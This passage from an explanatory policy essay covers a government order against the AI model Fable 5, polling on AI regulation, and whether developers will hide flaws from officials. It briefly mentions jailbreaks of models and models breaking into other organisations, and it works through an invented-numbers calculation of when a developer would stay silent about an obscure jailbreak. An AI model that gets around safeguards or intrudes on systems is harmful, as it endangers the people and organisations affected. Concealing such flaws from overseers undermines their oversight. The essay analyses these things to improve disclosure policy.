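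ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports an earlier, seemingly contrary survey of 1,976 adults, conducted on 25 February during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Respondents opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply by 45% to 35%, and 47% considered it overreach to penalise Anthropic. The government wanted fewer restrictions on Claude in February but more on Fable 5 in June, so people may have sided each time with whoever was being more cautious.

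People can also support a power without trusting those who hold it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That figure does not measure opinion of the June order, and one respondent frustrated with Trump complained that he regulated AI companies too little.

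### Will companies tell the government less?

Some critics argue that the order will make developers more secretive. An anonymous legal expert asked Bloomberg Government why a company would cooperate if it thought officials might act so aggressively on inaccurate tests. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the government singled out a company that had drawn attention to its own model's capabilities. Competitors might learn to say less about what their models can do.

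So far, developers have not obviously become more secretive. After June, OpenAI told the administration about its plans for GPT-6 Astra, Google gave officials early access to Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic agreed to share more than before. OpenAI and Anthropic also published accounts of their own models breaking into other organisations. Some of this information would probably have come out anyway, and outsiders cannot know how many flaws a company has not disclosed.

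A frightened company may also give officials access without being candid. It may hand over its model for testing because officials will notice if it does not, but it can more easily stay silent about a weakness that only its own engineers know.

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak and cares only about avoiding an order. If it stays silent, outsiders may find the jailbreak and report it, which leads to an order 60% of the time in this example with invented numbers. If the technique is simple and outsiders are 90% likely to find it, silence carries a 54% risk of an order, so the developer should tell the government if the risk from doing so is lower. If the technique is obscure and outsiders are only 20% likely to find it, silence carries a 12% risk, so the developer will tell the government only if the risk from doing so is below 12%.

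The Fable 5 order should therefore have little effect on reports of easy jailbreaks like Amazon's, which several companies reportedly found within days. The greater danger is that officials will never hear about obscure ones. A developer that cares about preventing harm will disclose more than this calculation suggests, but it would still be unwise to penalize disclosure.

Outside researchers could become more cautious too. Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon employees joked about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed without taking a product away from millions of people might now tell only the developer. A competitor has the opposite incentive, because contacting the federal government could get a rival's best model taken off the market.

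American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so within ten days. If a developer promptly reports a jailbreak and starts fixing it, officials could similarly promise it a set period to finish before they consider an order. They would need an exception for urgent dangers. A company that refused a request after that period would find it much harder to claim that it never had a fair chance.
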